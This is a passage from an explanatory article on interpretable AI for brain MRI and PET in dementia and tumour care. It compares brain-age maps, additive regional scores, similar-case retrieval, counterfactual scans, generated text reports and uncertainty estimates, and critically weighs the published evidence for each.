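The University of Southern California model that estimates an age for every voxel also compares a patient with healthy people, but it gives the difference in years. It subtracts the person's true age from the estimated age at each voxel. *Deep learning maps local brain aging in relation to cognition across human adulthood* (Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which the researchers trained on scans of 14,748 cognitively normal adults aged 19 to 100.

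Unlike Shapley values, local ages don't add up to the score. Our patient's hippocampus could look 80 and the back of her brain 66, and neither number would show how the clinic's software calculated 75. The advantage is that warm colours show the state of her tissue rather than how a model used it, at least if the scan is good. Head movement, for example, could presumably make large areas of the map look old.

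Even a good map is hard to interpret. Newcomb reports that in healthy adults, the frontal and temporal lobes consistently looked older than the parietal and occipital lobes, and the right half of the brain looked slightly older than the left. A frontal lobe that looks three years older than the patient may therefore be typical. The neurologist would need to compare the lobe's apparent age with the usual pattern as well as with the patient's true age.

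The researchers then applied the model to 1,102 cognitively normal people, 354 with mild cognitive impairment and 529 with Alzheimer's disease, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. The hippocampus, the amygdala and several other deep regions looked significantly older in the impaired groups, and people whose brains looked older did worse on cognitive tests. The researchers measured each person only once, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, so the maps show how groups differ, not how one brain changes. The study also didn't test whether the maps predict who will develop Alzheimer's disease.

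Some evidence on that question comes from a similar method called BrainAgeMap. *Regional brain aging patterns reveal disease-specific pathways of neurodegeneration* reports that the hippocampus aged faster in people whose mild cognitive impairment progressed than in people who stayed stable. People with older-looking temporal lobes also tended to have more tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, on PET scans. These findings make it more likely that the colours reflect disease. But a local age for the hippocampus would be worth showing for an individual patient only if it forecast better than hippocampal volume, which clinics can already measure. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of map on doctors. Andrei Irimia, who led the Southern California work, calls his team's method a research tool.

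### Making the score a sum of regions

Another approach is to build a risk model whose score is a sum with one term per region. Each region's contribution is then part of the calculation, as each patch's is in the retinal network that averages evidence from small patches. *RegionFM* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) does this with a foundation model, a large network that other researchers have already trained on many brain scans.

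Their program first outlines the regions and makes a separate image for each one. In the image for the left medial temporal lobe, for example, that region looks as it does on the scan, and the rest of the brain is a flat grey that matches the region's average brightness. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a simple weighted sum turns each list into one contribution $s_k$. The contributions then add up to a score $h$, which a standard formula converts to a probability:

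$$h=b_0+\sum_k s_k,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}$$

Suppose the starting value $b_0$ is −1, the temporal lobes contribute 1.2, the ventricles 0.8 and the frontal lobes −0.5. These add up to a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of impairment. Without the temporal contribution, the score would be −0.7 and the probability 33%. A doctor can check this arithmetic without relying on a separate explanation method that could distort it.

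The design reduces accuracy. Zhang and Tang tested it on two American collections, OASIS-1 (226 people, 93 of them with cognitive impairment) and NACC (552 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 552 without). The table gives the average AUC for their best foundation model.

| Model | OASIS-1 | NACC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scan, foundation model retrained | 0.760 | 0.938 |
| Whole scan, foundation model left as it was | 0.683 | 0.925 |
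| Sum of about 15 groups of regions | 0.730 | 0.848 |
| Sum of about 100 single regions | 0.556 | 0.659 |

The paper concludes that the sum of groups can approach the accuracy of a retrained whole-scan model. That is fair for OASIS-1, where results varied so much between repeated runs that the 0.03 gap between the two models means little. But on NACC, the summed model would rank a healthy person above a patient in about 15% of pairs, compared with 6% for the retrained model. Most of this loss must come from splitting up the scan, because the unmodified foundation model did nearly as well as the retrained one when given the whole scan. The sum of single regions was barely better than guessing on OASIS-1, perhaps because the foundation model had never seen an image that was almost entirely flat grey.

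An exact sum also doesn't solve the problems of suppressor and correlated regions. The scores in the earlier examples were all exact sums, both where a healthy region sharpened the score and where the left and right hippocampus could share credit in four ways.

In RegionFM, the flat grey fills the rest of the brain but stops at its edge, so every region's image still shows the outline of the whole brain. Other networks have reached 78% accuracy on Alzheimer's disease from little more than that outline. A contribution labelled "cerebellum" could therefore partly reflect shrinkage elsewhere, even though the sum of the regions' contributions is exact.

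A contribution of zero can also mislead. It means that a region looks average for the training data, and half the people in the NACC training data had dementia. A region could therefore contribute nothing to a patient's score and still look halfway between healthy and ill.

Zhang and Tang report that the lateral temporal, parietal and frontal groups of regions were among the five that differed most between patients and healthy people in both collections. The two medial temporal groups, which include the hippocampus, were not in the top five in either collection. Zhang and Tang cite earlier studies that support their top regions, but a neurologist would want to know why the hippocampus, the region she most expects, is missing. Some of its importance may have been assigned to neighbouring regions, or the foundation model may capture its size poorly when the surrounding tissue is removed. Zhang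 and Tang didn't test the display on clinicians.

### Which patients does she resemble?

StateViewer, developed at the Mayo Clinic, searches a large collection of scans from people with confirmed diagnoses. It finds the scans most like the patient's and uses their diagnoses to look for nine kinds of neurodegenerative disease. The program works with FDG-PET scans, not MRI, so our patient would need a second scan. *Mayo Clinic AI Tool Allows Rapid, Precise Identification of 9 Types* (Halsey, 2025) describes the output as colour-coded maps of the regions that match each disease pattern.

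If a program reaches its answer by matching scans, a doctor can see how it got there by looking at the matches. This is an advantage over an importance map drawn afterwards.

Barnard, Botha and colleagues (2025), in *An FDG-PET-Based Machine Learning Framework*, developed the tool on 3,671 people and report a sensitivity of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.93. They also ran a reader study on the difficult distinction between Lewy body dementia and posterior cortical atrophy, a disorder that damages the back of the brain and disrupts vision. Readers had 3.3 (±1.1) times greater odds of a correct diagnosis with the tool than with the usual procedure.

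Mayo Clinic's press release described this as "up to three times greater accuracy", which is a different claim. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the effect on accuracy depends on how accurate the readers were to begin with.

| Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with 3.3 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 70% | 89% |
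| 80% | 93% |

Accuracy can triple only if it starts at a third or lower, and a random guess between two diagnoses is right half the time. The improvement in the table is still large, and Halsey reports that readers also worked nearly twice as fast. The press release's other headline figure, that StateViewer identified the type of dementia in 88% of cases, is for the program working alone. David Jones, who directed the project, told AARP that the program and a clinician do best together.

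The reader study covered only one pair of diseases. It also compared the whole tool with normal practice, so it can't show whether the coloured maps added anything to the program's suggested diagnosis. Most reader studies of importance maps share this second limitation, so it is hard to say that matching works better. However, Ud Din and colleagues conclude from their review that explanations based on examples or medical concepts have improved clinicians' decisions in several studies, while the evidence for attribution maps is less clear.

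Matching can fail if scans resemble each other for reasons unrelated to disease. The diseased people in the Mayo collection came from Mayo's clinics, while most of the unimpaired people came from a population study. If the two groups' scans differed in some technical way, a patient's closest matches could be people scanned on the same machine rather than people with the same disease. Barnard and colleagues tested the program on an outside collection, which reduces this concern, but they acknowledge that their participants don't represent some other populations. The program is also less useful for a patient like ours, who may not have any of the nine diseases yet.

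For a patient at risk, the neurologist might prefer to see what later happened to similar people. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, built such a display for MRI. It finds the ten people whose scans are most similar to the patient's and plots their scores on a short cognitive test for up to six years. Two neurologists thought it could help them encourage patients to exercise or stop smoking, but feared it would frighten some patients. Ten people are too few for a forecast. If three of the ten declined, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

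### What would have to change?

A counterfactual scan is an edited copy of the patient's own scan that would receive a different score. The program looks for the smallest change that moves the score $S$ to a chosen target:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad S(x')=\text{target}$$

Here $x$ is the original scan, $x'$ is the edited one and $d$ measures how much they differ. A second network usually keeps the edited scan realistic, because otherwise the program could change the score by adding faint speckles that mean nothing to a doctor.

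For our patient, the program could edit the scan until the predicted age fell from 75 to 68. If the hippocampus grew and the ventricles shrank in the edited scan, the neurologist would learn that the model used their size to predict age. An importance map would only have marked where these regions were. Editing the scan could therefore address the complaint of the neurosurgeons who couldn't tell what a model had detected in the coloured areas.

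But many different edits can produce the same score. If the model adds eight years for each cubic centimetre of hippocampus lost, enlarging the hippocampus by 0.9 cubic centimetres would remove the seven-year gap. A smaller enlargement combined with changes elsewhere might also remove it. The doctor sees the edit the program found, which depends partly on how the developer defined "smallest".

The edit can also change healthy tissue. In the earlier example of a suppressor region, a patient with an average $R$ and a hippocampus of 2.9 cubic centimetres had a disease score of 1. The smallest edit that brings her score to 0 enlarges her hippocampus to 3.45 cubic centimetres and shrinks the healthy region slightly, to an $R$ of −0.17. A doctor could take both changes for signs of disease. The edited scan also shows only how to change the model's score, so it isn't a guide to treatment.

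In *GANterfactual* (2022), Mertes, Huber and colleagues showed 118 people a model's decisions about pneumonia on chest X-rays, explained with either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of importance map, LIME or LRP. People who saw the counterfactuals understood the model better and were more satisfied with the explanations. But the participants weren't medical experts, and seeing a healthy version of the X-ray may help them much more than it would help a radiologist, who already knows what a healthy lung looks like. The result is encouraging for explaining a score to patients, but it is little evidence that counterfactual brain scans would make neurologists more accurate.

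### Putting the map into words

Radiologists report their findings in words, so some developers turn the map into text. Singh and colleagues do this with fixed rules. They trained a network on 3,253 MRI scans to distinguish healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia, and drew an LRP map of each decision. They compared each region's relevance on the map, its volume and, for cortex, its thickness with the values expected in healthy people.

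The program mentions a region only if all of these measures that apply to it are abnormal by more than two standard deviations. It calls the abnormality mild up to three standard deviations, moderate up to four and strong beyond that. If it finds many abnormal regions in one lobe, it names the lobe instead. For a 68-year-old woman with mild cognitive impairment, the summary named the left temporal lobe and part of the left ventricle.

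LRP often puts colour in the wrong places on brain scans, and this rule sensibly keeps stray patches over normal tissue out of the text. But it also hides some of what a doctor should know about the model. If the network relied on a healthy region, whether as a suppressor or as a shortcut, the text would leave it out because the region's volume is normal. The report would then describe only the part of the model's behaviour that makes anatomical sense. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture the network's whole decision process.

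They interviewed four radiologists and two neurologists about the displays. The radiologists preferred the text because it resembled their own reports, and found the heatmaps of limited use. The neurologists wanted no more than three to five key facts and a measure of how certain each suggestion was. These opinions come from four interview sessions, and nobody measured whether the text improved diagnosis.

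A large language model can write more fluent text, but it can't correct a bad map that it is given as fact. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, trained networks to sort brain tumours into three types, and the best was right 96% of the time. Their program draws a heatmap, treats the brightest part as the tumour, and looks up which atlas regions it covers. It then passes a list of those regions to a language model, which writes a report on how the tumour might affect them.

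The best heatmaps, from Grad-CAM++, overlapped the real tumours with an average Dice score of only 0.384. If the highlighted area and the tumour were the same size, about 62% of the highlighted area would lie outside the tumour. Even this score is inflated, because the researchers chose the brightness cut-off for each scan that best matched the true outline, which would not be available for a new patient.

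The anatomical step adds more errors. The largest group in the data had tumours of the pituitary, a gland that hangs below the brain and isn't part of the cortical atlas. For these patients, the program can only name the labelled regions that the highlighted area overlaps. The language model might then describe the effects of damage to a part of the cortex that the tumour didn't touch.

Nguezet and colleagues scored the reports for varied vocabulary, readability and smooth flow between sentences. A report that names the wrong lobe could still score well on all three. The mistake would be harder to notice in a well-written paragraph than on an importance map, where a surgeon can compare a misplaced patch of colour with the tumour on the scan. The researchers also told the language model to discuss possible treatment strategies, which even an accurate importance map can't support.

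### How sure is the software?

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) have built a display that shows the uncertainty in AI analysis of meningiomas, tumours that grow from the membranes around the brain. Doctors often monitor these tumours for years and need to know whether they have grown. Software can outline a tumour and calculate its volume, but UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis* (2026) notes that current models "treat each case the same, as if its outputs are definitive".

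The method is called evidential deep learning. In its usual form, the network gives each voxel separate amounts of evidence for tumour and for normal tissue, instead of a single probability. If both amounts are small, the program marks the voxel as uncertain. The researchers combined several networks with different designs to calculate a range for the tumour's volume and map the uncertain areas.

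Suppose a meningioma measures 10.0 cubic centimetres one year and 10.8 the next. If the range for the change runs from −0.5 to 2.1, the surgeon can see that the tumour may not have grown. Such ranges are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that 95% ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time.

Guennoun and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, report that their volume ranges were well calibrated and that the uncertain areas matched the places neuroradiologists found ambiguous. The outlines had a median Dice score of 0.93, and 0.92 in 353 patients from outside the original data. According to the preprint, the training data were 1,655 scans from 788 patients.

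These are good results for a measuring tool, but a high Dice score doesn't guarantee that doctors will approve of an outline. *Expert-centered Evaluation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation* found that such scores correlated poorly with experts' judgments of outlines on scans taken after surgery for glioblastoma. HospiMedica's *Automated AI Tool Enables Uncertainty-Aware Meningioma Volume Tracking on MRI* reports that the San Francisco researchers want future tests to use data from several centres and outlines from several experts, to see whether the software reports more uncertainty where experts disagree. The researchers haven't yet shown that doctors make better decisions when they see the ranges. Software can also report low uncertainty when it is wrong about a scan unlike those it was trained on.

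The display also concerns the edge of a visible tumour, not a risk spread across the whole brain. Still, a brain-age score could come with a range too. The main tool in the Amsterdam study missed patients' true ages by 6.6 years on average. If those errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 95% of them are within about 16 years either way, so the patient's score of 75 would have a range of 59 to 91. Disease presumably accounts for some of that spread, so the range overstates the measurement error. But a neurologist who saw it beside the red patches would have good reason to give little weight to a gap of seven years.
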